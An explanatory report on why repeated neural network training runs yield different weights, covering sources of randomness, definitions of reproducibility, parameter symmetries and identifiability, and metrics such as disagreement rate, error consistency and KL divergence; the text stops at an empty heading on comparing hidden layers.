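# Reproducibility of neural network training: why repeated runs end with different weights, and when they compute the same function

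## What counts as getting the same model twice?

The reproducibility of neural network training is the extent to which a second run of a training procedure produces the same network as the first. Most computer programs give the same answer when run again on the same data, but two training runs almost never end with the same weights. The two networks still often score about equally well and answer most questions alike. Whether they are "the same model" depends on what one compares, and engineers, scientists and auditors have reason to compare different things.

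### Training in outline

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the output a score for each of ten kinds of object. Successive layers of simple arithmetic combine the input with the parameters to produce the output. A teaching example in *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for mathematicians, has 23 parameters. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion, which is small by current standards.

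Training is a search for weights that make the function do a given job. The search needs a measure of failure, the loss: a single number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the right answers and small when they are close. The gradient of the loss shows, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises if that weight goes up a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the opposite way, then computes the gradient afresh and repeats. Using all the examples at every step would cost too much, so each step uses a small batch of them, B:

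w_new = w_old − η · ∇L_B(w_old)

Here w stands for all the weights together, L_B for the average loss on the batch, and ∇L_B for its gradient. The learning rate η sets the step size. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples.

Even a modest experiment takes many such steps. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes. They used 50,000 training pictures, batches of 512 and 500 epochs, so one training run (a single execution of the procedure, from initial weights to the network the researchers keep) took roughly 49,000 updates. The loss of a deep network has many minima, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), and practitioners seldom struggle to find weights with a low loss on the training examples. Many different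 sets of weights therefore fit those examples well, and nothing in the procedure steers two runs towards the same set.

A network can have low loss on its training examples and still do badly on new ones, so researchers split their data into three sets. They train the network on batches from the training set and use the validation set to make choices along the way, such as the learning rate or when to stop training. The test set is used only at the end, to compute the published score.

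### Where chance enters

Two runs of the same code on the same data can part ways at five points:

- Initial weights. The search has to start somewhere, and it starts from random numbers.
- Data order. The software shuffles the training set, usually before every epoch, so the batches differ from run to run.
- Augmentation. Many procedures alter each picture at random before the network processes it, for example by cropping it or flipping it left to right. This stretches a limited data set further.
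- Dropout. At each step the software sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero, a guard against fitting the training examples too closely.
- The order of arithmetic. A graphics processor (GPU) adds up long sums in parallel and rounds as it goes, so a different order of addition can change the last digits of the result.

The first four draw on a pseudo-random number generator, whose output is determined by its starting number, the random seed. An experimenter can give each source its own seed, as *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) does for initial weights, data order and augmentation. With all three seeds fixed, its set-up produces the same network every time. Some procedures use fewer of the sources. In the language-model runs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), only the initial weights and the order of the data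 are random.

A random seed does not control the order of arithmetic. In Summers and Dinneen's set-up, the variation came from cuDNN, a library of basic network operations for GPUs. They could only switch this variation on or off, and switching it off slowed the operations by about 15%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with the other sources of variation held fixed, networks gave identical answers on an ordinary processor but still disagreed somewhat on GPUs and similar chips. The paper calls the remaining disagreement unavoidable, which is too strong because the variation from cuDNN can be switched off. Many practitioners do not know that the problem exists. In a survey of 900 people by Pham and colleagues (2020), cited in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022), 84% were unsure or unaware that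 the implementation of an experiment causes any variance.

### Five levels of sameness

"The same model" can mean at least five things. The table runs from the most demanding to the least.

| Level | Two runs match if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same bits | every weight is equal down to the last binary digit | compare the two files |
| Same function | the networks give the same output for every possible input | prove it; a test covers only the inputs one tries |
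| Same predictions | the networks give the same answer to each item of a stated test set | compare the answers item by item |
| Same score | the networks get the same share of the test set right | compare two numbers |
| Same conclusion | the experiment supports the same finding, such as "method A beats method B" | repeat the comparison and its analysis |

Two networks that match at one level generally also match at the levels below it, but not necessarily at the levels above. Suppose two networks classify the same ten pictures, and the first gets only picture 3 wrong while the second gets only picture 7 wrong. Both score 90%, but their predictions differ on those two pictures, so they also compute different functions and have different weights.

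Networks can have nearly the same accuracy and still give different answers on many inputs. Summers and Dinneen trained a network 100 times, varying every source of randomness. Accuracy stayed close to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points, but two of these networks gave different answers on 10.7% of the test images on average, or about 1,070 out of 10,000. This share is called the disagreement rate, though people in industry usually call it churn.

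Two networks can agree on every item of a test set and still differ on other inputs. Networks with different weights can also be functionally identical, meaning that they give the same output for every possible input, because some changes to the weights, such as renumbering the units within a layer, don't change the function.

Two models with bit-identical weights are guaranteed to compute the same function only if they run on the same software and hardware. Strictly speaking, the function depends on the arithmetic used to evaluate the weights as well as on the weights themselves. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, held a language model's weights fixed and changed only the routine that computes one of its internal operations, and the generated text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts.

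Unlike the other four levels, which concern a pair of networks, "same conclusion" concerns a whole experiment. Gundersen and colleagues divide it into analysis reproducibility and interpretation reproducibility. Their example is an attempt to reproduce a 1998 result on handwritten digits, that a convolutional network (a design suited to images) beats a plain dense one. If the new networks give every test image the same label as in 1998, the attempt has *outcome reproducibility*, which is the level of "same predictions". If the labels differ but the original analysis, a comparison of error rates, still favours the convolutional network, it has *analysis reproducibility*. If the investigators use another measure of performance and still reach the original conclusion, it has *interpretation reproducibility*.

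Outsiders can rarely check the first of these, because only 4% of AI studies share their outcomes, according to a 2018 count that Gundersen and colleagues cite. The 1998 paper did not share its outcomes. A later survey, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), uses the same scheme but accepts an outcome that is "adequately similar" to the original. This standard is easier to meet, but it doesn't specify how many labels can change.

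### Repeatability, reproducibility, replicability

Three ordinary words are supposed to sort all this out, and they have a tangled history. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' professional society, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its definitions turn on who does the work and with what:

- *Repeatability*: the same team gets the result again with the same experimental set-up.
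- *Reproducibility*: a different team gets the result with the same set-up, using the original authors' own code, data and other materials.
- *Replicability*: a different team gets the result with a different set-up, using materials that it developed independently.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes its two title terms mainly by whether the data are the same. Reproducibility means "obtaining consistent results using the same input data", with the same code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. For repeatability, the report refers to metrology, the science of measurement, where the word describes how close measurements are when one operator takes them with the same equipment in quick succession.

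These two bodies disagreed for some years but now roughly agree. The older usage goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his students to leave their theses so that a single command would rebuild the figures. He called this reproducible research, and Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes his boast that "a clerk can do it". Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces the reversal to a 2009 machine learning workshop paper by Chris Drummond, who used "replicability" for what others had called reproducibility and gave almost no reason. ACM adopted the reversed sense in 2016, citing the vocabulary of metrology, which put it at odds with both computational science and the social sciences. It swapped the words back in 2020, as recorded in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). ACM did not change the badges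 on older papers, so "replicated" on a badge from before mid-May 2020 means what "reproduced" means today.

Donaghy and colleagues call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible only if it gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as reproducible if the same code, data and environment yield the same results under the same evaluation.

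The National Academies' definitions also don't cover a common case, in which a team reads a paper, writes its own code and trains on the same public data set, as in the handwritten-digit example. Neither of the Academies' terms applies, because reproduction requires the original code and replication requires new data.

The rest of this report uses ACM's current definitions of repeatability, reproducibility and replicability. Repeatability refers to one team rerunning its own procedure, reproducibility to another team using the original code and data, and replicability to another team using its own code, its own data or both. Bitwise determinism means that repeating a computation gives exactly the same result.

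None of the three words specifies a level of sameness, so a claim also needs to state the level. *TabOmics* (2026), which presents a model for biological data tables, shows why. Its release includes the training recipes with their settings and seeds, but rerunning them will not recreate the published weights bit for bit. The GPU runs were not set up for bitwise determinism, and one seed was not yet fixed for some stages, so the artificial training tables cannot be regenerated exactly. Anyone can still repeat the evaluation, because the released weights are the ones that produced the paper's numbers.

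### Who needs which level

An engineer hunting a bug wants a repeated run to produce the same weights, bit for bit or close to it. If a network misbehaves after one training run and not after the next, the engineer has no reproducible fault to study. Chen and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners at Huawei, who wanted to keep the randomness while testing because it exposes more faults, but struggled to reproduce a fault once they had found it. Some also feared that fixing the seed would reduce performance.

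A scientist comparing two methods needs repeated runs to lead to the same conclusion. Identical bits can even mislead, because a fixed seed gives the same score every time and doesn't show how much the score would change with another seed. The remedy is to train the same recipe again with new seeds and look at the spread, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of the ruler. In that project, the spread between training runs was about twice the error bar that papers usually quote, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

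Summers and Dinneen's figures show how variation between runs can hide a small improvement. If method B is better than method A by 0.1 percentage points on average, and both methods' scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.26 points, B will score lower than A in about two out of five comparisons of one run each, assuming normally distributed scores.

Auditors and regulators may want to know whether the model on the market behaves like the model that passed inspection. Matching behaviour is enough for that, even if the weights differ. They may also want to know whether a developer trained the model as it says it did, using only the declared data. Repeating the training doesn't settle this second question. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs that both follow the declared procedure, but start from different initial weights, end at different and equally valid parameters,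 so an auditor has no single correct result to compare against.

Short stretches of training are easier to check. Given the weights saved at one point and the exact batches that followed, an auditor can replay a few steps and check whether they produce the weights the developer reported. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that states verify a training run's architecture, settings and data by re-running parts of it this way in a data centre that both sides trust.

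Because of rounding, even a correct re-execution may not match the original bit for bit, as *Hawkeye* (2026) notes. An auditor must either tolerate small differences, which could let some cheating go undetected, or require arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine. Donaghy and colleagues took the second approach for OPEN-1B. They published the weights at every hundredth step, along with the data and the code, so that anyone with a single ordinary machine can replay a step and compare the bits. No such machine could replay the whole run, so they rely on many auditors who each certify a few steps.

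## Why can different weights compute the same function?

A network with two hidden units is enough to show why some changes to the weights have no effect on what a network computes. A unit is a network's basic working part: it multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. Hidden units sit between the input and the output. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Consider the network

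f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(1 − x)

Unit A has incoming weight 1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 2. Unit B has incoming weight −1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3. The graph of f has three straight pieces, with slope −3 for x < 0, −1 for x between 0 and 1, and 2 for x > 1.

### Swapping, rescaling and averaging

A computer stores this network unit by unit as the list (1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 3). If B comes first, the list becomes (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2). All six entries have changed, but the network still adds the same two terms, so f is the same.

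Multiplying A's incoming weight by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 leaves the function unchanged. The unit then contributes 0.5·ReLU(4x) instead of 2·ReLU(x), and these are equal for every x because ReLU(4x) = 4·ReLU(x). At x = 3, both give 6. The bias must be multiplied by the same factor as the incoming weight. A's bias is zero, so it stays the same, but B would become 0.75·ReLU(4 − 4x). This works for any positive factor but not for a negative one, because ReLU(−x) is not −ReLU(x).

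Changes like these, which alter the weights but not the function, are called parameter symmetries. They make it risky to average weights. The original list and the swapped list both compute f. Their average is (0, 0.5, 2.5, 0, 0.5, 2.5), which gives both units an incoming weight of 0, so they ignore x and the output is 2.5·0.5 + 2.5·0.5 = 2.5 for every input. Anyone who wants to average two trained networks must first match up their units.

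### Counting the copies

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. This is true for any activation function, as long as all units in the layer use the same one. A layer with m hidden units has m! possible orders (m × (m − 1) × … × 1). Ten units have 3,628,800 orders, and two layers of ten units have about 13 trillion combinations of orders.

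Some activation functions add further symmetries. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Since this can be done independently for each of the m units, it multiplies the number of equivalent sets of weights by 2^m. With ten units, sign changes and reorderings together give about 3.7 billion sets of weights for one function.

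With ReLU, the copies can't be counted because every unit has a continuous range of possible scales, but we can count how many parameters the rescalings make redundant. If the example network also has a bias at its output, it has seven parameters, but five numbers fix its function: the positions of the two kinks, the change of slope at each, and the overall height. The other two parameters only set the scales of A and B. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) prove a general version in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. The number of functions needed to come within ε of every function a given network shape can compute with bounded weights grows like ε^−(S−H), where S is the number of parameters and H is the number of hidden units that can be rescaled. Without the symmetry, it would grow like ε^−S.

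Other components have symmetries too, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects the common ones. Batch normalisation divides a unit's values by their spread, so multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number has no effect, even without a matching change downstream. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score does not change them.

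Attention, the core operation of the transformers behind current language models, has a much larger family. An attention layer computes a query and a key for each word and scores pairs of words by multiplying queries with keys. If X holds the input, with one row per word, the table of scores before softmax is

(X·W^Q)(X·W^K)ᵀ = X·W^Q·(W^K)ᵀ·Xᵀ

up to a constant factor. The weight matrices W^Q and W^K enter only through the product W^Q(W^K)ᵀ. For any invertible matrix g, one can replace W^Q by W^Q·g⁻¹ and W^K by W^K·gᵀ. The g⁻¹ and g meet in the middle and cancel. If queries and keys are 64 numbers long, g has 4,096 entries to choose freely. The same cancellation works between the matrix that produces the values (the content that attention passes on) and the output matrix that follows it. Most transformers also run several attention "heads" side by side, and these can be reordered like hidden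 units.

### Does the function determine the weights?

Suppose someone can evaluate f at any input but cannot see the weights. The kinks at 0 and 1 are where the units switch on or off. The slope changes by 2 at the first kink and by 3 at the second, which gives the size of each unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. Far to the left the slope is −3, so only the unit with slope change 3 is on there. Together, these facts determine every weight, except for the order of the units and their scales. A network is identifiable if all weights of the same architecture that compute its function are related to its own by the standard symmetries (reordering and sign flips for tanh, reordering and positive rescaling for ReLU).

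For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Héctor Sussmann settled the question in 1992. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates his theorem for a network with one input and one output: two irreducible networks compute the same function if and only if swaps and sign flips turn one into the other. A network is reducible if any of these holds:

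- some unit has outgoing weight zero;
- some unit has incoming weight zero;
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias;
- two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases.

In each case fewer units could compute the same function, so the function does not determine all the weights. If two units are identical, for example, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function. Weights drawn at random have zero probability of being reducible. But as Farrugia-Roberts points out, training is not a random draw, and it may favour weights with redundant units.

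Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result to tanh networks of any depth. In these networks, the function determines even the number of layers and units. To rule out coincidences, they require that biases be non-zero and differ in size, that weights be non-zero, and that certain ratios of weights not be simple fractions.

ReLU networks are harder to analyse because a unit outputs zero over half its range, which can erase detail from earlier layers. Some changes to the weights, such as swapping units 1 and 2, preserve the network's function whatever the weights are. Deng and colleagues prove that reordering and positive rescaling are the only such changes in fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, if one considers only quasianalytic maps (very smooth ones, each determined everywhere by its behaviour near a single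 point). Even so, a particular network may not be identifiable, because it may have extra freedom that others lack, which researchers call hidden symmetry.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, showed that networks of some shapes can avoid hidden symmetry. Their theorem covers networks with one output whose layers never widen from the input to the last hidden layer and have at least two units each. For every such shape, there is a network whose weights match those of any "general" network of the same shape that computes the same function, up to reordering and rescaling. Almost all networks are general; the condition rules out accidents such as two units that exactly cancel. The proof recovers the weights from the folds in the function, much as the kinks revealed A and B. Folds made by the first layer are straight, while those made by later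 layers bend where they cross earlier ones, which helps identify the layer that made each fold. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but it doesn't establish that any particular trained network is one.

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) covered a different set of architectures, those in which no layer is narrower than the input. In these architectures, random weights have a positive probability of having no hidden symmetries. They also have a positive probability of having some, because *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) had already shown that networks with hidden symmetries make up a non-negligible set. The 2019 paper also found that when a network has no hidden symmetries, one can often recover its weights in practice by querying it.

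Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways hidden symmetry arises. First, a unit may never switch on. For example, suppose a second-layer unit computes ReLU(−h₁ − h₂ − 1) from two first-layer outputs. Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, the unit always gives zero, and small changes to its weights don't change the network's function. Second, two units in neighbouring layers may never be on together, so the weight between them is irrelevant. Third, a later layer may flatten a region where earlier layers had built up detail. Fourth, a layer's outputs may occupy only a flat slice of the available space, so a unit in the next layer can tilt its weights around that slice without changing the function.

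To see how common this is, they drew 5,000 random settings for each of several shapes and estimated the functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the function. A network that reaches the maximum probably has no hidden symmetries. The shares that reached it, with input and hidden layers of equal width, were:

| | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
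|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| Five hidden layers | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetry quickly becomes more common as networks get deeper. Widening the hidden layers makes it less common only if the input is widened too. With the input dimension held at 5, wider hidden layers slightly lowered the share of networks without hidden symmetry. The estimated shares may be too low, but they can't be too high. They also describe weights before training, and Grigsby and colleagues left open how the functional dimension changes during training.

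Two papers from May 2026 go further. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) removes nearly all the restrictions on shape. It shows that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is an identifiable network whose near neighbours in weight space are all identifiable too. These networks are identifiable among all networks of the same shape, not only among "general" ones. In the tanh networks of Sussmann's theorem, having no superfluous units guarantees unique weights up to symmetry. The paper shows that this guarantee fails for some deep ReLU networks, which have no superfluous units but still have a continuous range of other weights that compute the same function. These networks are not isolated cases.

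Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give an exact test for one family: two hidden layers, the first with at least two units but no more than the number of inputs. Setting aside degenerate weights, which have zero probability in a random draw, only the signs of the second hidden layer's weights and biases matter. The network fails to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these is true:

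- a second-layer unit has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on;
- a second-layer unit has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off and acts as a plain linear function;
- all second-layer units have a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and all their other weights and biases are negative.

In the last case, one can shift the bias of that first-layer unit and compensate in the second layer. With ten units in each hidden layer, the paper's bounds put the identifiable share of weight space between 99.0% and 99.5%. The test also leads to an algorithm that decides whether two such networks compute the same function, so one need not rely on sampling. It runs in polynomial time, which means its running time does not grow exponentially with network size. The method does not extend easily to deeper networks. The paper constructs a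 network with three hidden layers in which each neighbouring pair is identifiable but the whole is not, so one can't work through a deep network pair by pair.

### When the data leave the function open

Symmetric copies of a network give the same output for every input, so symmetry cannot explain why Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed. The networks disagreed because the training data allowed more than one function.

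The two-unit network can show this as well. Suppose the training set contains just three examples taken from f: an input of −1 with the answer 6, an input of 1 with the answer 2, and an input of 2 with the answer 4. The function

g(x) = 2 + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(1 − x)

also passes through all three points. It has the same architecture, two hidden units and an output bias, and its training loss is zero, like that of f. But f(0) = 3 while g(0) = 4, and at x = −10 they give 33 and 24. No swapping or rescaling turns f into g.

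The architecture has seven parameters, and the three training examples impose three equations, so the weights can move around f in four directions without raising the loss. Two of these directions only rescale A and B. The other two change the function but keep it correct on the training data. Large networks can have far more such directions. Zhao and colleagues note that the lowest-loss weights often form a high-dimensional set instead of separate points, and they attribute much of this to symmetry. The directions that symmetry doesn't explain matter more for reproducibility, because moving along them changes the network's outputs on new inputs.

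Sometimes we can identify exactly which weights the training data leave undetermined. If one corner pixel is black (zero) in every training picture, the weights attached to it are always multiplied by zero, so they can take any value without affecting the training loss. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) calls the general case input-nullspace invariance, meaning that first-layer weights can change in any direction orthogonal to every input in the data without changing the outputs on those data. The outputs on other data can still change, so two networks that agree on every training example may label a later picture differently if that corner pixel is bright.

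A learning problem does not leave this freedom if its loss is strictly convex, meaning that the loss halfway between any two different parameter settings is lower than the average of the losses at those two settings. Such a loss has at most one minimum, because if two settings tied for lowest, the point halfway between them would be lower still. For example, fitting a straight line to the three examples by least squares has a strictly convex loss, and its only solution is roughly y = 4.57 − 0.86x. Any method that reaches the minimum finds that line, wherever it starts. The network's loss is not strictly convex. On the three examples, f and its swapped copy both have zero loss, but the weights halfway between them compute the constant 2.5, which has a mean squared error of about 4.9.

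### What the distance between weights shows

The usual measure of distance between two networks is the straight-line distance between their lists of weights. If it is zero, the networks compute the same function, provided they run on the same arithmetic. But a large distance does not show that their functions differ. The original list for f has length 4 (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and lies 3.5 away from its swapped copy, which also computes f. Rescaling A by a factor of 1,000 moves the weights about 999 away without changing the function.

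Two networks can also compute very different functions when the distance between their weights is small. In that rescaled copy, A's outgoing weight is 0.002. Reducing it by 0.002 sets it to zero, which removes the unit's contribution, and the output at x = 10 drops from 20 to 0. In the original network, the same reduction changes the weight from 2 to 1.998 and the output from 20 to 19.98.

Putting both networks into a standard form before comparing them partly solves this problem. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure that removes redundant units, flips signs until the remaining incoming weights are positive, and sorts the units. The resulting lists are identical if and only if the two networks compute the same function. For ReLU networks, one can fix each unit's scale and then sort the units, but hidden symmetries remain. Sorting also works better for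 exact copies than for separately trained networks, because a small difference in one weight can change a unit's place in the order.

Even a perfect standard form would only reveal whether two functions differ. It would not reveal by how much, or whether they differ on inputs that anyone will ever use. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, report an earlier result that holds for any depth, as long as the first hidden layer has at least three units: there are networks whose outputs shrink towards zero on all inputs while the weights needed to produce them grow without limit. Three ReLU units are enough for an example:

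t(x) = 100·ReLU(x + 0.0001) − 200·ReLU(x) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.0001)

This function is zero everywhere except for a spike at x = 0, which is 0.01 high and 0.0002 wide. Its output is always within 0.01 of that of a network whose weights are all zero. But the slope changes by 200 at the top of the spike, so the product of the middle unit's incoming and outgoing weights must have an absolute value of 200. Rescaling the unit doesn't change this product, so at least one of the two weights always has an absolute value above 14.

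## How is agreement between two trained networks measured?

Distance between weights is a poor guide to whether two networks behave alike, so most comparisons start from what the networks compute. Both networks are given the same inputs, and then either their outputs or the values in their hidden layers are compared. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), calls the first functional similarity and the second representational similarity. Outputs are easier to compare because each has a fixed meaning. For example, the third output is the score for the same class in both networks, whereas hidden units can come in any order.

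### Counting different answers

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two networks give different answers. It can be computed on unlabelled data. But it doesn't show how confident the networks were or which of them was right, and it is hard to interpret without knowing their accuracy.

Suppose two networks each answer 94% of 10,000 items correctly, so each makes 600 errors. If they give the same wrong answers on the same 600 items, they never disagree. If they have no errors on the same item, they disagree on 1,200 items, or 12%, which is the maximum because they agree whenever both are right. In general, if the error rates are e₁ and e₂, the disagreement rate lies between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂ (or 1, if the sum is larger than 1).

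If two networks are each 94% accurate and their errors are independent, the first is right and the second wrong on 0.94 × 0.06 = 5.64% of items. The reverse happens equally often, so exactly one network is right on 11.28% of items. Both are wrong on another 0.36%, where they may or may not give the same wrong answer. They therefore disagree on between 11.28% and 11.64% of items.

These baselines help interpret a raw disagreement rate. For the two 94% networks, a rate of 4% is about a third of what independent errors would produce. Two networks with 99% accuracy cannot disagree on 4% of images, since the maximum is 2%. Summers and Dinneen's networks, with accuracy near 90%, disagreed on 10.7% of images, while independent errors would have given at least 18%, so their errors overlapped considerably, but far from completely.

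Raw agreement also depends on accuracy. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two observers who are each right 95% of the time and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items. At 72% accuracy, this falls to about 60%.

### Correcting for accuracy

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a score called error consistency, for which independent errors give zero and perfect overlap gives one. Let c_obs be the share of items on which the networks are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share expected from independent errors. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

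κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Suppose the two 94% networks disagree on 400 items, and exactly one of them is right each time. Then c_obs is 0.96, c_exp is 0.8872 and κ is about 0.65. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the accuracies are equal, κ can be interpreted as the proportion of items on which one network copies the other. Here, it is as if the second network copied the first on about 65% of items and answered independently on the rest.

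This formula is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters. It can also be applied to the networks' answers instead of to whether those answers are right. The expected agreement then depends on how often each network gives each answer. With ten equally common classes it is 10%, and the same pair of networks scores 0.96 instead of 0.65. Even if their errors were independent, they would score about 0.87. This version corrects for chance matches between labels but not for the agreement that comes from both networks being accurate, so anyone who reports a kappa needs to say which version it is.

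Error consistency also has weaknesses. If both networks are wrong, it counts them as agreeing even when their answers differ. It is undefined if neither network makes an error, and zero if exactly one of them is perfect. A difference in accuracy also lowers the highest possible κ, to 0.50 for networks with 94% and 84% accuracy. This rarely matters for repeated runs of one procedure, because their accuracies are usually close. Sampling noise does matter for such runs. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend estimating the interval by resampling the test items many times and recomputing κ each time.

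Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, trained a model to pick the one true statement out of three about a picture. Two runs used the same 2,000 training items but different seeds, 13 and 73. Each run made 39 errors on the 1,000 test items, but the two gave different answers on 17 of those items.

Disagreement on 17 items is low, because two runs with 39 errors each could have disagreed on anything from 0 to 78 items, and independent errors would have given about 75 or more. Since the runs made equally many errors, the number of items that only seed 13 got right equals the number that only seed 73 got right, and the total of the two is even. Because 17 is odd, the runs must also have given different wrong answers on at least one item. They therefore shared at least 31 of their 39 error items, and κ was at least 0.79.

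Pairwise disagreement rates understate how many items depend on the run. In Hoque and Hossain's experiments, pairs that differed only in the seed disagreed on 16 to 32 items. Over twelve runs, which also varied the amount of training data, 92.0% of items were right every time and 1.8% were never right. The other 6.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. Klabunde and colleagues describe a measure for groups of networks called ambiguity, which is the share of items on which at least two members disagree. Adding networks to the group can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so the figure means little without the number of runs.

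### Comparing probabilities

Classifiers and language models usually produce a probability for every possible answer, and the disagreement rate uses only the top one. Two common measures use them all. If p(x) and q(x) are the two networks' lists of probabilities for input x, the mean squared difference over N inputs is

(1/N) · Σᵢ ‖p(xᵢ) − q(xᵢ)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for one input is

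KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) · log₂( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. One then averages it over the inputs. It is the number of extra bits per answer, on average, that one needs to encode answers drawn from p with a code designed for q. Here are both measures for two questions with two possible answers:

| First network | Second network | Same top answer? | Squared difference | KL, first to second |
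|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | no | 0.0008 | 0.001 bits |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | yes | 0.30 | 0.66 bits |

The disagreement rate counts only the first question, where the two networks give almost the same probabilities but rank different answers first because the top two are nearly tied. The other two measures are much larger for the second question, where both networks rank the same answer first but only one gives it a probability near 1.

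Mean squared difference can be computed on probabilities or on the raw scores that go into softmax, and researchers have used both. The choice affects the result. Adding 5 to every raw score in one network doesn't change its probabilities, but it creates a squared difference of 25 per class between scores that were identical. When the measure is computed on probabilities, rare outcomes barely affect the result. If one network gives an answer a probability of one in a thousand and the other gives it one in a million, that answer adds about a millionth to the squared difference, but about 0.01 bits to the KL divergence from the first network to the second.

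KL divergence is not symmetric. In the table's second row, it is 0.66 bits from the first network to the second but 1.70 bits in the other direction. It is also infinite if an answer has zero probability under q but not under p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by averaging the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint, (p + q)/2.

For language models, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures the average KL divergence per token (a word or piece of a word) between models trained with different seeds. Earlier studies correlated the models' surprisals instead. A token's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal.

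Two models' surprisals can be perfectly correlated even when their probabilities differ. Suppose a language has three words, and a model that ignores context gives them probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A second model differs only in temperature, a setting that makes probabilities more or less extreme, and gives them probabilities of 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. The surprisals are 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits for the first model, and 0.39, 2.39 and 4.39 bits for the second. Each 1-bit increase in the first model's surprisal corresponds to a 2-bit increase in the second's, so the correlation is exactly 1. Yet the KL divergence from the first to the second is 0.16 bits, because the second model is more confident.

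Two models can also make nearly identical predictions while their surprisals are almost uncorrelated. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two untrained models that assign every token nearly the same probability. KL divergence, however, requires both models to use the same set of tokens, which is true of repeated runs but often not of models from different developers.

### The largest difference

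An average can hide a rare but gross difference. The worst-case difference over a set S of inputs is

max ‖p(x) − q(x)‖ over all x in S

The measured difference between f and g, the two functions from the previous section that fit the same three training examples, depends heavily on S. Their worst-case difference is 0 on the three training inputs. Over all inputs between −1 and 2, it is 1, at x = 0, and the mean squared difference is 0.22. Over all real numbers, the difference has no maximum, because f and g have different slopes to the left of zero and the difference grows without limit as x goes to −∞.

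One can rarely compare two large networks on every input in the range of interest, so the largest difference found on a test set is only a lower bound on the worst case. It also depends on a single test item, so it can change a lot from one test set to another.

### Comparing hidden layers

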